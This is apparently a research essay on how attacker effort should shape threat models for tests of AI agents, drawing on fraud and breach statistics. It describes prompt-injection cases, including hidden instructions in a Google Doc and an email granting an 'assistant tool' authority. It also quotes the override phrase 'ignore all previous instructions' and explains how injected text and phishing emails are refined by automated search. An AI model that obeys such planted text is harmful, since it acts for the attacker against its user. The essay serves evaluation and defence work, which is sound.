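# What Real Attackers' Effort Implies for Threat Models of AI Agents

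## Attacker effort and the argument from ordinary crime

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools to act on a user's behalf, for example by sending email or making payments. Agents read web pages, messages and documents that strangers wrote, so a stranger who wants money or information can try to attack the user through the agent. Developers and researchers who test agents against such attacks have to choose which ones to test. One position draws on ordinary crime. Its supporters say that most fraud is simple, takes little effort and is reused, so tests should give most weight to low-effort attacks that look like everyday fraud, and less to attacks that researchers refine by repeated trials against the target.

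Whether they are right depends on facts about criminals and agents, and on what a test is for. It also depends on the difference between how much work an attack took and what the attack looks like, which people in the debate often blur.

### Agents and the attacks on them

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's operation as a loop. The agent receives standing instructions from its developer and a request from its user. It may fetch extra material from a database and reason in writing about the next step. It then issues a tool call, which names a tool and gives the details it needs, such as an address and a message. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to everything else in the model's working text, and the loop starts again. The working text is the weak point because it combines the developer's rules,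 the user's request and the contents of an unknown web page into one sequence with only textual markers between them, whereas a conventional program has separate channels for separate inputs.

Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) set up a simple agent of this kind, an inbox assistant, for their experiments in *AgentPhishing*. The assistant receives an email's sender, subject, body and links. It then chooses an action, such as reporting, archiving, replying or clicking a link, and drafts a reply if needed.

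A threat model is a statement of who might attack a system, what they want, and what they know and can do. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) assumes that a web agent's attacker controls some of what the agent sees on a page, either by hosting a malicious site or by inserting content into a legitimate page through an advertisement or a compromised widget. Whether an agent looks safe in testing can depend on which threat model is used.

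Social engineering means using deception and persuasion to get a target to act against its own interests or those of the person it works for. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives the example of a refund desk, where a customer claims that a refund never went through and the support worker, human or AI, can issue another.

Phishing is social engineering by message, typically an email that leads the reader to a fake site or asks for a secret. *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026) describes a test scenario in which the user's inbox contains a link to a shared project timeline. The link opens a copy of the Microsoft 365 login page at an address that resembles the company's own, and anyone who enters a password there gives it to the attacker.

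Business email compromise (BEC) is fraud in which criminals use a forged or hijacked business email account to redirect payments or obtain information. In the usual pattern, according to the Better Business Bureau, a North American consumer organisation, a scammer posing as the chief executive emails the accountant to ask for a wire transfer or gift cards, often giving a plausible reason.

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places instructions in material an AI system reads, to make the system obey the attacker instead of its user. OpenAI recounts that early attackers could simply edit a Wikipedia article to include orders for any AI agent that visited it. Fortune (2025) reports that after OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, security researchers showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could manipulate the browser's agent.

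Sources define these terms differently. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classes prompt injection as a type of social engineering. Meller distinguishes it from the phishing in most of 1Password's scenarios, because there the agent does what the user asked and the request happens to lead somewhere dangerous. Meller's narrower usage is more helpful for comparing attacks, since a phishing email can defeat an agent without containing any text addressed to a machine.

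### What counts as effort

Attacker effort is the labour, money, skill and trial runs spent on an attack, whether or not it succeeds. Security certification already has a way to measure it. In *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), written for evaluators of tamper-resistant hardware, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA assigns points for time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to samples, equipment and the window of opportunity. An hour in which a machine runs unattended counts for a third as much as an hour of human work.

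The same scheme separates identification, which is finding an attack and showing that it works, from exploitation, which is repeating it on another device. ENISA assumes that a different attacker does the exploitation, following a step-by-step script from the first. The distinction also applies to software and fraud. One skilled person may spend weeks on a text that a thousand unskilled people can then paste into an email in seconds, so a count of attacks by effort depends on whose effort it includes.

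An attacker's effort is different from their technical sophistication, though the two are easily confused. STIX, a standard format for exchanging information about attackers, records them in separate fields. OASIS Open (2025), which publishes the standard, explains that an attacker with minimal skill may have the resources of an organized crime ring, and a highly skilled one may have very few.

Romance-baiting fits the second description. A scammer befriends or courts a stranger by text message for weeks or months, then steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed five scam victims and 145 insiders, most of them survivors of trafficking into scam compounds. The scams required little technical work. Workers copied and pasted from scripts, and one recalled hearing that a replica trading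 site, including its source code, cost a little over 200 dollars. A newcomer can buy most of the rest too. *Scam centres* (2026), by GI-TOC, a research organisation that studies organized crime, lists scripts, databases, customer-management software and money laundering among the services on sale.

Gressel and colleagues found from insiders' accounts and staffing data that 87% of the roughly 300 staff in one division in Myanmar worked on finding victims and building their trust. Many such workers are coerced, so the syndicate's wage bill would also be a poor measure of the hours the fraud takes.

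Official sources can make ordinary crimes sound more technical than they are. *Business Email Compromise* (2024), a notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), calls BEC a "sophisticated scam". Some cases involve breaking into an account, but others need only a forged sender name and knowledge of who pays the bills. Those take careful targeting but hardly any technical skill.

Researchers who test machine-learning systems tend to measure an attacker's effort in queries, the inputs the attacker tries on the target. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues object in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that this leaves out human time. They cite a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors, in which the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last of the top four to submit, so it looks efficient only if time is ignored.

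The effort behind an attack is separate from whether it succeeds and how much harm it does. A mass mailing that a spam filter stops takes as much effort as an identical one that gets through. The loss from a forged payment request depends on the size of the payment, and very little on how long the scammer spent writing the request.

### Four levels of effort

A scale with four levels is enough to sort most of the attacks on people and on agents.

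1. **Mass-sent fixed text.** The attacker writes one message and sends it to everyone. One of 1Password's scenarios imitates this kind, an email advertising a vacuum cleaner at 80% off with a link to a fake shop.
2. **Text tailored to a target.** The attacker finds out something about the recipient and uses it, as in the forged request from a chief executive to the firm's own accountant.
3. **Live conversation that adapts to replies.** Romance-baiting belongs here, since the operator changes course according to what the victim says.
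4. **Text refined by repeated trials against the target system or a copy.** The attacker tries a version, observes the result, revises and tries again. Attacks at this level are optimized attacks.

Attacks at each higher level draw more on information about the target. They usually take more effort too, but not always. A months-long courtship at level 3 can take far more labour than a level 4 attack in which software does the revising, and Tan and colleagues remark that anyone able to run a scoring loop against commercial AI services already has the basic capability for their attack.

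The level of an attack also does not determine whether it is static, meaning a fixed text that does not change in response to the defence. Most static attacks are at level 1 or 2, but a text that took thousands of trials to find becomes static once someone saves it and sends it unchanged.

### Effort and form

The other dimension is form. The content of a naturalistic attack could pass for ordinary fraud or correspondence addressed to a person. A machine-directed attack contains text that only makes sense if it is meant for an AI system to read. Combining form and effort gives four types of attack. In the table, "low effort" means levels 1 and 2, and live conversation fits neither row.

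| | Naturalistic | Machine-directed |
|---|---|---|
| **Low effort** | A mass phishing email, such as the fake vacuum-cleaner sale | A web page that says "ignore all previous instructions" |
| **Optimized** | A phishing email that the attacker refined by trials on the agent | An injected text that the attacker found by automated search |

The bottom row of the table shows what optimization involves. To produce naturalistic emails by trial and error, Tan and colleagues had one language model edit a set of writing instructions and a second model write emails from them. The first model also judged whether a sample of the emails was realistic, under a rule that excluded explicit instruction overrides and invented system messages. If the sample passed, the target agent received a fresh batch of emails written from the same instructions, and the procedure kept the edit only if the agent did worse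 than before. One of the resulting emails would not look odd to a busy colleague. It comes from a supposed integration architect who mentions Thursday's meeting, reports that a data migration is on track, and asks for an access token to finish the setup.

Automated search for machine-directed text works similarly, but the text need not be realistic. An attacker with access to a model's parameters can calculate how changing each piece of the text would affect the output, then alter the text step by step until the model complies. Attackers without that access can evolve or sample many variants and keep those that work. Some searches produce strings of characters that mean nothing to a human reader. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 papers on prompt injection attacks and found automated search in 14 and manual design or other rules of thumb in the other 23.

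Attacks can be more or less naturalistic in form. A prompt injection that outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025 opens naturalistically, as a polite follow-up to a meeting about restructuring, with a list of action items. The second half is not naturalistic, because it addresses the reader's "assistant tool" and states that the tool has full authorization to retrieve employee profiles.

Discussions of realism in agent testing often contrast "low-effort, naturalistic" attacks with "optimized, adversarial" ones. These are the top-left and bottom-right cells of the table, so the comparison changes both effort and form. If an agent ignores the fake sale but obeys a garbled string, we can't tell from this comparison whether it failed because of the thousands of trials behind the string or because it is vulnerable to text aimed at machines. A fairer test keeps the form fixed and varies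 the effort. Tan and colleagues came close to this by comparing emails from unrefined and refined instructions, and refinement alone made four of their six agents much more susceptible.

The comparison leaves out the top-right and bottom-left cells, and each is a problem for a different shortcut. Hiding a one-line command in a web page takes as little effort as writing a scam email, so criminals' preference for low effort doesn't imply that tests should use natural-looking scams. A heavily refined email can also look like ordinary fraud, so a collection of old phishing emails isn't a sufficient test even if real attacks look ordinary.

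Wang and colleagues report that researchers still evaluate defences and benchmarks mainly against hand-written templates, which is nearly the reverse of the complaint that research concentrates on optimized attacks. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) does criticize existing tests of web agents as unrealistic or too generous to the attacker, but a tester can make that mistake at any level of effort. For example, a hand-written command takes little effort, but the test is unrealistic if the command is placed where no outsider could write.

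### The argument in four premises

The idea that attack research should reflect what real attackers do is older than AI agents. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), which dealt with inputs designed to make a machine-learning model err, argued that anyone who studies a set of attack rules in the name of security should give at least one motivating example, preferably a real-world scenario. Apruzzese and colleagues later added that real attackers do not launch attacks that are too expensive. In 2026, *Beyond Predictable Paths*, by Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, made a similar observation in a discussion of agents. It says that attackers overwhelmingly prefer cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing and credential theft, and have not yet used attacks optimized against the target model on a large scale. It cites Apruzzese's paper in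 support, so the two statements are not independent. It also argues that optimized attacks deserve attention in advance because of the damage they could do, so one can accept the observation about criminals without concluding that tests should leave out such attacks.

Written out in full, the argument from ordinary crime has four premises, the last of which carries the conclusion:

1. Most real attacks are low-effort.
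2. The same will hold for attacks on AI agents.
3. Evaluations of agents should estimate the harm to expect in use.
4. Low-effort attacks, being the most common, will cause most of that harm, and should therefore carry most weight.

Fraud complaints, breach investigations and interviews with insiders help test the claim that most real attacks are low-effort. Evidence about which attacks are missing from those records is also relevant, because reported crimes include only those that victims noticed and chose to report.

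Direct evidence about attacks on agents comes from newer sources, such as scans of the public web for injected instructions and AI companies' accounts of the attempts they see. Indirect evidence comes from the economics of crime. Criminals' tendency to save effort should carry over to attacks on agents if the reasons for it apply equally when the target is a machine, but it may not if those reasons depend on the target being a person.

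What an evaluation should estimate depends on its purpose, so no survey of criminals can settle it. A company deciding whether to release a product may want a forecast of losses, while an engineer comparing two defences may want to know which one fails first as attacks get stronger.

The step from "most common" to "most harm" depends on numbers that crime reports do not contain. The expected loss from attacks is a sum over kinds of attack,

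expected loss = Σ (number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success),

and frequency is only the first factor. Benchmarks supply estimates of the second in the form of attack success rates, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal in a given test. The third depends on what the agent has permission to do, since an agent that can only draft replies exposes its user to less than one that can make payments.

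None of the four premises is about what an attack looks like. Anyone who wants tests to favour natural-looking attacks, as well as low-effort ones, must also claim that attackers will keep writing for human readers when an agent opens the mail. The wording of attacks found in the wild is the evidence for or against that claim.

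## What fraud and breach reports show about effort

Two yearly reports cover most of this topic. The FBI counts complaints from victims of internet crime, and the telecommunications company Verizon analyses data breaches at organizations. Both sort cases by the type of crime, how the attacker got in, and the money or data lost, but neither records how much work an attack took. Anyone checking whether most real attacks are low-effort therefore has to infer the effort from the type of crime.

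### Complaints and losses

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* records 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion, 26% more than in 2024. Each complaint has at most one crime type. The table lists the types most relevant to attackers' effort, with shares and averages calculated from the FBI's totals.

| Crime type | Complaints | Share of complaints | Reported losses | Share of losses | Average loss |
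|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 19.0% | $0.22 billion | 1.0% | $1,100 |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 8.8% | $0.12 billion | 0.6% | $1,400 |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 7.2% | $8.65 billion | 41.4% | $118,500 |
| Non-payment and non-delivery | 56,478 | 5.6% | $0.50 billion | 2.4% | $8,900 |
| Tech and customer support fraud | 47,794 | 4.7% | $2.13 billion | 10.2% | $44,700 |
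| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 3.2% | $0.80 billion | 3.8% | $24,600 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 2.5% | $3.05 billion | 14.6% | $123,000 |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 23,159 | 2.3% | $0.93 billion | 4.5% | $40,100 |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | 0.4% | $0.03 billion | 0.2% | $9,000 |

Which attack is typical depends on whether we count complaints or losses. Phishing is the most common type of complaint, but investment fraud caused the largest losses. BEC accounts for one in forty complaints but one in seven dollars lost, and its mean loss per complaint is 109 times that of phishing. A few very large thefts may pull these means up.

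A company that wants to know which frauds its staff are most likely to report would look at the complaints, and an insurer would look at the losses. For the expected-loss sum, complaints usually reflect attacks that got far enough for someone to report them, and the loss figures add the harm per success. Neither column includes the number of attempts, because few people report an email they deleted.

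The shares of complaints are uncertain because many complaints have no listed crime type. The types in the FBI's list add up to 768,452 complaints, which leaves 240,145, or 24% of the total, without one. These complaints account for only 3% of losses, an average of about $2,400 each. They may well be mostly low-effort, high-volume fraud, but the FBI gives no breakdown. If only complaints with a listed type are counted, phishing's share rises from 19% to 25% and BEC's from 2.5% to 3.2%.

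The mix has also shifted towards frauds that cost victims more. Phishing complaints fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025. Over the same period, investment fraud complaints rose from 39,570 to 72,984, and investment fraud's share of all reported losses grew from about 37% to 41%. BEC complaints were a little over 21,400 in both 2023 and 2024, then rose to 24,768 in 2025.

A second US agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), collects consumers' reports of fraud. Investment scams also had the largest losses in its 2025 figures, at $7.9 billion, according to AARP, an organization for older Americans. Since both agencies rely on victims who come forward, they could be missing the same frauds.

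The FBI also labels complaints that mention AI. In 2025 it received 22,364 of these, 2.2% of all complaints, with losses of about $893 million, or 4.3% of all losses. The label can apply to any crime type, so the table already includes these losses. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of them. Only 135 BEC complaints mentioned AI.

The FBI compares the $632 million with the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud overall, and concludes that many victims don't realize how much AI may be involved. But the same gap would appear if most investment scammers didn't use AI. Victims can also suspect AI when none was used. The figure therefore reflects how often people mention AI and is only weak evidence of how often criminals use it.

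AI could still change how much labour a given kind of fraud takes. The FBI describes investment scammers who use AI to quickly generate thousands of conversations, each of which looks different to its recipient. An adaptive conversation is at level 3 on the effort scale whether a person or a program writes the replies, but using a program takes far less labour.

### The work behind each fraud

The FBI defines phishing as unsolicited emails, texts and calls that claim to come from a legitimate company and ask for personal, financial or login details. Most phishing fits level 1 or level 2, depending on whether the sender tailored the message. Calls fit less well because a caller can respond to what the victim says, but the FBI doesn't count them separately.

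Investment fraud usually takes much longer. Cryptocurrency schemes account for $7.2 billion of the $8.65 billion, and the FBI describes them as long-term scams, run largely by criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia. They resemble the romance-baiting that Gressel and colleagues studied, but the first contact may also come through an advertisement. Victims may also join a group of supposed insiders. A fake trading platform shows victims invented profits, and the scammers offer them loans to invest more. When victims try to withdraw their money, the scammers demand taxes and fees.

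All of this is level 3. In 2025, an FBI operation contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% did not yet know they were being scammed. This gives some idea of how long the deception can last.

The FBI classes tech support fraud and government impersonation as call-centre crime. Together they led to more than 80,000 complaints and $2.9 billion in losses. In December 2025 Indian police, working with the FBI, broke up a network near Delhi that had defrauded more than 600 Americans. Complaints linked the network to $48.7 million in losses. Call-centre fraudsters may follow a script, but they have to hold a live conversation with each victim, so the work is at level 3 even when it takes no technical skill.

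BEC is harder to assign to a level. In March 2025, an elderly buyer in Missouri was about to complete a property purchase when an email arrived, apparently from the title company, with instructions to wire more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. One well-timed message is level 2, but the sender had to know about the sale, and the FBI says the email was "compromised", which suggests that the criminals had broken into an account first. Other BEC criminals use phone calls or virtual meetings, which are level 3.

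The criminals in the same case also did work that doesn't show in the wording of an email. They arranged a route for the money and used it for at least two large thefts. The receiving account belonged to a victim of a different scam, who had instructions to forward $1 million to Hong Kong. A month later, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account, though its bank was able to issue a recall.

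Extortion can take little effort or a lot. The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion, in which a criminal threatens to publish sexual images of the victim. Sometimes the first message is already a threat, and the sender may only be pretending to have a picture, so the attack takes no more effort than a mass mailing. More often, according to the FBI, victims believe they are talking to someone their own age, or to someone offering something of value, and the criminal threatens them after obtaining images.

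Several large complaint types can't be placed because they describe what the victim lost but not how the thief got it. Personal data breach, identity theft and card fraud together make up 117,905 complaints, or 12%. For example, a thief may have obtained a card number from a phishing page, a hacked shop or a stolen letter.

### How intruders get into organizations

Complaints to the FBI are a poor measure of break-ins at companies. Ransomware, which blocks access to a victim's systems until the victim pays, accounts for $32 million of the reported losses. The FBI warns that this figure excludes lost business, wages and repairs, and that some victims report no loss. A single attack on the British retailer Marks & Spencer in April 2025 led to an estimated £300 million in losses, according to *2026 DBIR* (2026), Verizon's yearly Data Breach Investigations Report.

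Verizon analysed 22,624 breaches from 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025. It counts an incident as a breach only if an unauthorized person is confirmed to have obtained data. The cases come from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic investigators, police forces and insurers. Ransomware appeared in 48% of these breaches but in 0.4% of complaints to the FBI, so the two reports cover very different sets of crimes.

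Leaving aside employees' errors and misuse, Verizon looked at how each breach began:

- Exploitation of a software flaw: 31%, up from 20% the year before.
- Phishing: 16%.
- Credential abuse, which means logging in with someone else's password or access key: 13%, down from 22%.
- Pretexting, in which the attacker talks the victim round under a false story: 6%.

About a third of the fall in credential abuse comes from a change in how Verizon counts breaches. Verizon added pretexting to its list of starting points this year, and cases that involve both used to count as credential abuse. Under the old count, the figure would have been 16%. Credential abuse is still the most common of these attack methods when Verizon counts it at any stage of a breach, at 39%.

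Changes in data collection may also explain part of the rise in exploitation. Verizon gained new contributors and gathered more data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns. If one group uses one flaw against several hundred companies, that adds several hundred breaches to the count. Verizon acknowledges that such changes influence its data but doesn't estimate their effect on the 31%.

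Social engineering was the main pattern in 3,814 breaches, or just under 17%. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) gives the share as both 16% and 17%. The count excludes many breaches in which a phishing email was only the first step in a longer intrusion.

Verizon's distinction between phishing and pretexting is more useful than the total for judging effort. A phisher sends a message and waits, while someone using a pretext converses with the victim by phone, chat or email and responds to what they say. This distinction matches the one between level 2 and level 3 almost exactly.

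Verizon describes a common pretext in which attackers sign an employee up for spam services to flood their inbox. An attacker then messages the employee on Microsoft Teams, claims to be from the IT help desk and offers to fix the problem if the employee shares their screen. Once connected, the attacker works from the employee's computer. The method requires time and a plausible manner, but no malicious code or software flaw.

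Data on blocked emails come closer to a count of attempts. Verizon drew on 3.7 billion messages from email security systems. Of the attacks those systems stopped, about 80% were plain phishing, 10% carried malware, 5% tried to get the recipient to phone the attacker, and 3% resembled business email compromise (BEC), for instance by asking for a change of bank details. So roughly nine in ten needed no conversation. By contrast, more than a quarter of the breaches that began with either phishing or pretexting began with pretexting. Live conversation seems more common among successful attacks than among attempts, but the comparison is rough because much pretexting happens by phone and never passes through an email filter.

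How a breach begins is also a poor guide to the work that follows. Verizon classes 61% of breaches as System Intrusion, its category for more complex attacks that combine malware with hacking skills. Only 10% fall into a separate category for simple attacks on web applications. After getting in, a ransomware group may still have to move between machines, gain higher privileges and find the valuable data.

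Much of that work relies on tools and access that someone else has prepared. Intruders increasingly control machines through the same remote-management software that IT departments use, and Verizon found that its use in these breaches grew by 240% in a year. They can also avoid breaking in themselves by buying access to hacked networks from brokers, who typically asked about $700 for an ordinary account and $1,300 for an administrator's. These prices are low for a company's network, but they don't cover the work that follows entry.

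### Whether a ready-made exploit is low effort

An exploit is code or input that uses a flaw in software to make it do something its owner doesn't want. Its developer typically tries it on a copy of the software, sees what happens and revises it until it works, which is level 4. Anyone who has the finished exploit can then send it unchanged to every vulnerable machine on the internet, which is level 1. ENISA's scheme separates these two stages for tamper-resistant hardware, but breach statistics combine them, so the use of exploits, the largest of Verizon's starting points, could belong at either end of the scale.

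There is good evidence that intruders reuse old exploits heavily. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a public catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Verizon examined the 991 catalogued flaws with detectable attacks over the past year and found that nearly half came under attack almost every day. About 80% of these frequently attacked flaws had entered the public register of flaws before 2024. Old exploits keep working because companies are slow to install fixes. In 2025, companies fully repaired only 26% of the catalogued flaws on their systems, and the median full repair took 43 days.

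Attackers also ignore most of the flaws available to them. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a report from the security company VulnCheck, divides the number of flaws newly known to be under attack in the first half of 2026, 495, by the number of flaws published in the same months. The ratio was 1.4%, down from 2.7% in late 2023. Some of the 495 date from earlier periods, and some of the newly published flaws will come under attack later, so the ratio is not the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit, though people often read it that way. A cleaner measure comes from VulnCheck (2026), which found that attackers had exploited 1% of the flaws published in 2025 by the end of that year.

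The ratio has fallen mainly because people are finding many more flaws. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted over 100,000 new ones between January and mid-November 2026, more than twice the total for all of 2025, and that VulnCheck credits AI with helping to find most of them. But Garrity found that attackers targeted roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about as many as in earlier periods. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, attackers had used 14, or 1.3%.

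A low share of exploited flaws is consistent with high effort, because many flaws may be useless to criminals and attackers could be spending months on the few that remain. VulnCheck's other figures suggest that some are. Of the flaws from 2025 that ransomware groups used, VulnCheck (2026) traced 56.4% to zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before it is publicly known. About a third still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026, so whoever used them had to build one or get it privately. Across all kinds of attackers, Garrity found that 23% of newly exploited flaws showed evidence of exploitation on or before the day they were published.

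These findings are consistent with heavy reuse, because VulnCheck counts flaws while Verizon counts breaches. VulnCheck counts a flaw once whether a spy agency uses it once or criminals use it ten thousand times. So multiplying Verizon's 31% by VulnCheck's 23% would not give the share of breaches that began with a zero-day.

Criminals who use AI also seem to rely on familiar methods. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave Verizon data on 793 attackers it caught misusing its service between March 2025 and February 2026. The typical attacker sought help with about 15 techniques, and the median technique already appeared in 55 known malicious programs or tools. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with at most one known example. However, Anthropic sorted the requests using a catalogue of established techniques, so an entirely new technique would have had no category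 of its own. The sample also includes only attackers whom Anthropic detected.

On balance, sending a known exploit to an unpatched machine is a low-effort way to break in, and the age of the most attacked flaws suggests that it is common. Developing an exploit takes more effort, and so does a zero-day campaign by the group that built the exploit. Verizon's 31% combines all of these, with no breakdown by type.

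### From crime types to effort levels

With these cautions, we can place the main categories on the four-level scale, though the placements are judgements because neither the FBI nor Verizon recorded effort. We also extend the scale beyond the messages it was designed for, to exploits and stolen passwords, by treating anything sent unchanged to many targets as level 1.

| Category | Level | Reason |
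|---|---|---|
| Phishing (FBI and Verizon) | 1 or 2 | The message may be generic or tailored |
| Non-payment and non-delivery | 1 | A fake shop or listing is usually the same for every visitor |
| Extortion | 1 or 3 | Includes both mass-sent threats and long deceptions |
| Business email compromise | 2 or 3 | One tailored email may be enough, or the criminal may have to keep up an exchange |
| Investment, tech support, government impersonation and romance fraud | 3 | The scammer usually has to talk the victim round |
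| Credential abuse | 1 or 2 | Intruders try leaked passwords in bulk or buy a login for one company |
| Pretexting | 3 | The attacker responds to the victim |
| Exploitation of a flaw | 1 or 4 | The answer depends on whether one counts the work of the user or the developer |

The total for each level is a range. The lower figure includes only categories that belong to that level alone, and the higher figure adds every category that might belong there.

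| Level | Share of FBI complaints | Share of FBI losses | Share of Verizon breaches, by first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mass-sent fixed text | 6–33% | 2–4% | 0–60% |
| 2. Tailored text | 0–21% | 0–16% | 0–29% |
| 3. Live conversation | 17–29% | 60–75% | 6% |
| 4. Refined by repeated trials | Not identifiable | Not identifiable | 0–31% |
| No placement possible | 47% | 21% | 34% |

Low-effort attacks (Levels 1 and 2) account for 25–36% of complaints, 3–19% of losses and 29–60% of breaches. Among complaints assigned a level, they make up 46–67%. The premise that most real attacks are low-effort is therefore plausible for complaints, but not certain. It has better support if we count attempts, given the mix of blocked emails.

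The premise fails for money lost by the FBI's complainants. Level 3 accounts for at least 60% of reported losses, even if all BEC and extortion losses are assigned to other levels. Without investment fraud outside cryptocurrency, level 3 still accounts for 53%.

A supporter of the premise could reply that a scripted scam call is also low-effort, because the caller needs little training and no technical knowledge. Nearly all the fraud that has been classified by effort would then count as low-effort, both by number and by loss. But this definition measures skill and ignores labour. A test built on it would also have to include long conversations, because a set of fixed phishing emails would miss the frauds that cost victims most.

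Level 4 is the hardest to detect. A criminal might test an email against a spam filter a thousand times before sending it, but the victim would file the same complaint as someone who fell for a first draft. The table therefore gives no share of complaints or losses for level 4, but this is not evidence that such refinement is rare. To learn how common it is, investigators would have to recover attackers' drafts, test logs or purchase records, and neither the FBI nor Verizon publishes a count of cases in which anyone has recovered them.

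## How far reported crime represents all attacks

An attack has to pass through several stages before it appears in the FBI's tables, which gives four populations, each contained in the one before:

1. **Attempts**: all the attacks that anyone launches.
2. **Successes**: attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.
3. **Detected successes**: successes that the victim or someone else notices.
4. **Reported successes**: detected successes that someone reports to whoever compiles the data.

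Suppose a phisher emails 100,000 people. Sixty of them type in a password, forty of those later find out they were tricked, and three tell the authorities. An email filter might count most of the 100,000 emails, while a complaint database would contain only the three reports. The claim that most attacks are low-effort could therefore be true for one of these groups but not another.

| Source of data | What it mainly samples | What it tends to miss |
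|---|---|---|
| Complaints to the authorities | Reported successes | Crimes that victims didn't notice or thought too minor to report |
| Surveys of victims | Detected successes, reported or not | Crimes that victims didn't notice or have forgotten |
| Breach investigations | Detected successes at organizations | Small cases, and intrusions that nobody found |
| Email-filter counts | Attempts that the filter recognized | Messages good enough to get through, and other channels |
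| Decoy systems | Attempts by people who probe many machines | Attacks on a chosen target |

Data from honeypots and email filters are both likely to overstate the share of attempts that take little effort. A honeypot is a decoy computer that defenders put online to watch who attacks it, and an intruder who wants one particular company's files has no reason to touch it. Counts of blocked emails miss any email that an attacker revises until the filter lets it through.

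Complaints also mix successful attacks with failed ones. According to the FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025), about 74% of the fraud reports that people aged 60 and over filed in 2024 mentioned no financial loss. Many of these people had spotted the fraud and avoided it.

### Attacks that nobody notices

The technical report for the UK's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT, 2026) acknowledges that organizations can only tell researchers about the breaches they have found. The time intruders spend inside a network before anyone finds them gives some evidence of how much organizations miss. In Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which draws on the company's investigations in 2025, the median was 14 days overall, but 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had taken IT jobs under false pretences. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy program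 that gives intruders continued access, averaged 393 days. These figures cover only intrusions that somebody eventually found, so they don't measure how many are still undetected.

Whether an attack is discovered depends on the attacker's goal as well as their skill. Criminals who want a ransom have to tell the victim about the attack, while spies benefit if the victim never finds out. In 44% of the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated, the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attackers, compared with 14% of all cases. Investment scammers also benefit when victims find out late, and most of the cryptocurrency-fraud victims the FBI contacted in 2025 didn't yet know they were victims.

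Even when a victim discovers an attack and it enters the statistics, how much effort the attacker made can stay hidden. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) points out that many organizations keep their logs for only 90 days, so they can't see how an intrusion lasting nearly 400 days began. Individuals often know even less. In research for the UK government, most victims were unsure how or why criminals had targeted them, and many felt unlucky.

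### Crimes that nobody reports

The best check on complaint data is a survey that asks a random sample of people about crimes they experienced, whether or not they reported them. ONS, the UK's statistics office, uses such a survey to estimate that individuals in England and Wales experienced 4.5 million frauds in the year to June 2026. The national reporting service received 348,944 reports directly, or about one for every thirteen frauds. This is only a rough reporting rate, because some of those reports may come from businesses, which the survey leaves out, and many victims tell their bank instead. Two industry bodies passed on about 1.4 million further reports.

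The survey also gives some support to the premise that most attacks are low-effort. ONS found that victims had no contact with the offender in 79% of frauds in the year to March 2025, so live conversation could have played a part in at most about a fifth, as far as the victims knew. However, the thieves may have worked hard to obtain the card and account details they used.

American estimates suggest that reporting is rarer still, and that it varies with the size of the loss. The FTC cites a study that compared customer records from nine of the agency's legal cases with complaints about the same companies. It found that 2.0% of victims had complained in cases with an average loss below $1,000, and 6.7% in cases with a higher average loss. None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, so the study doesn't show how often people report the largest frauds.

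The estimated total depends mostly on how often victims report losses of $10,000 or more, which is unknown. People who lost that much filed 13% of the loss reports in 2024, but their losses made up 93% of the money. If the 6.7% reporting rate applies to every loss of $1,000 or more, Americans lost $195.9 billion that year. If victims reported every loss of $10,000 or more, the total falls to $31.3 billion, about a sixth as much.

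The Consumer Federation of America (2026), a campaign group, estimates that scams cost $148 billion in 2025, about seven times what victims reported to the FBI. Its estimates for cryptocurrency fraud and AI-enabled fraud are also about seven times the reported losses. Using the same multiplier raises the total but leaves each type's share unchanged, so the estimates can't show whether complaints misrepresent the mix of scam types.

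Businesses also report selectively. DSIT found that only 40% of the businesses that had identified a breach or attack reported their most disruptive one to anyone outside. Of those that didn't, 72% said it wasn't significant enough. This suggests that minor attacks are the most likely to be missing from official records. DSIT also suspects that badly hit organizations may be less willing to take part in its survey, though it has no direct evidence of this.

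Crime reports can be compared with the known victims of one ransomware gang, Hive, because FBI agents spent months inside its systems before shutting it down in January 2023. According to The Record, the agents learned that only about 20% of Hive's victims had gone to law enforcement. PBS reports that the FBI offered decryption keys to some 1,300 victims around the world. Ransomware is hard to overlook, so most victims who didn't report the attack must have known about it.

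### Cases that reach an investigator

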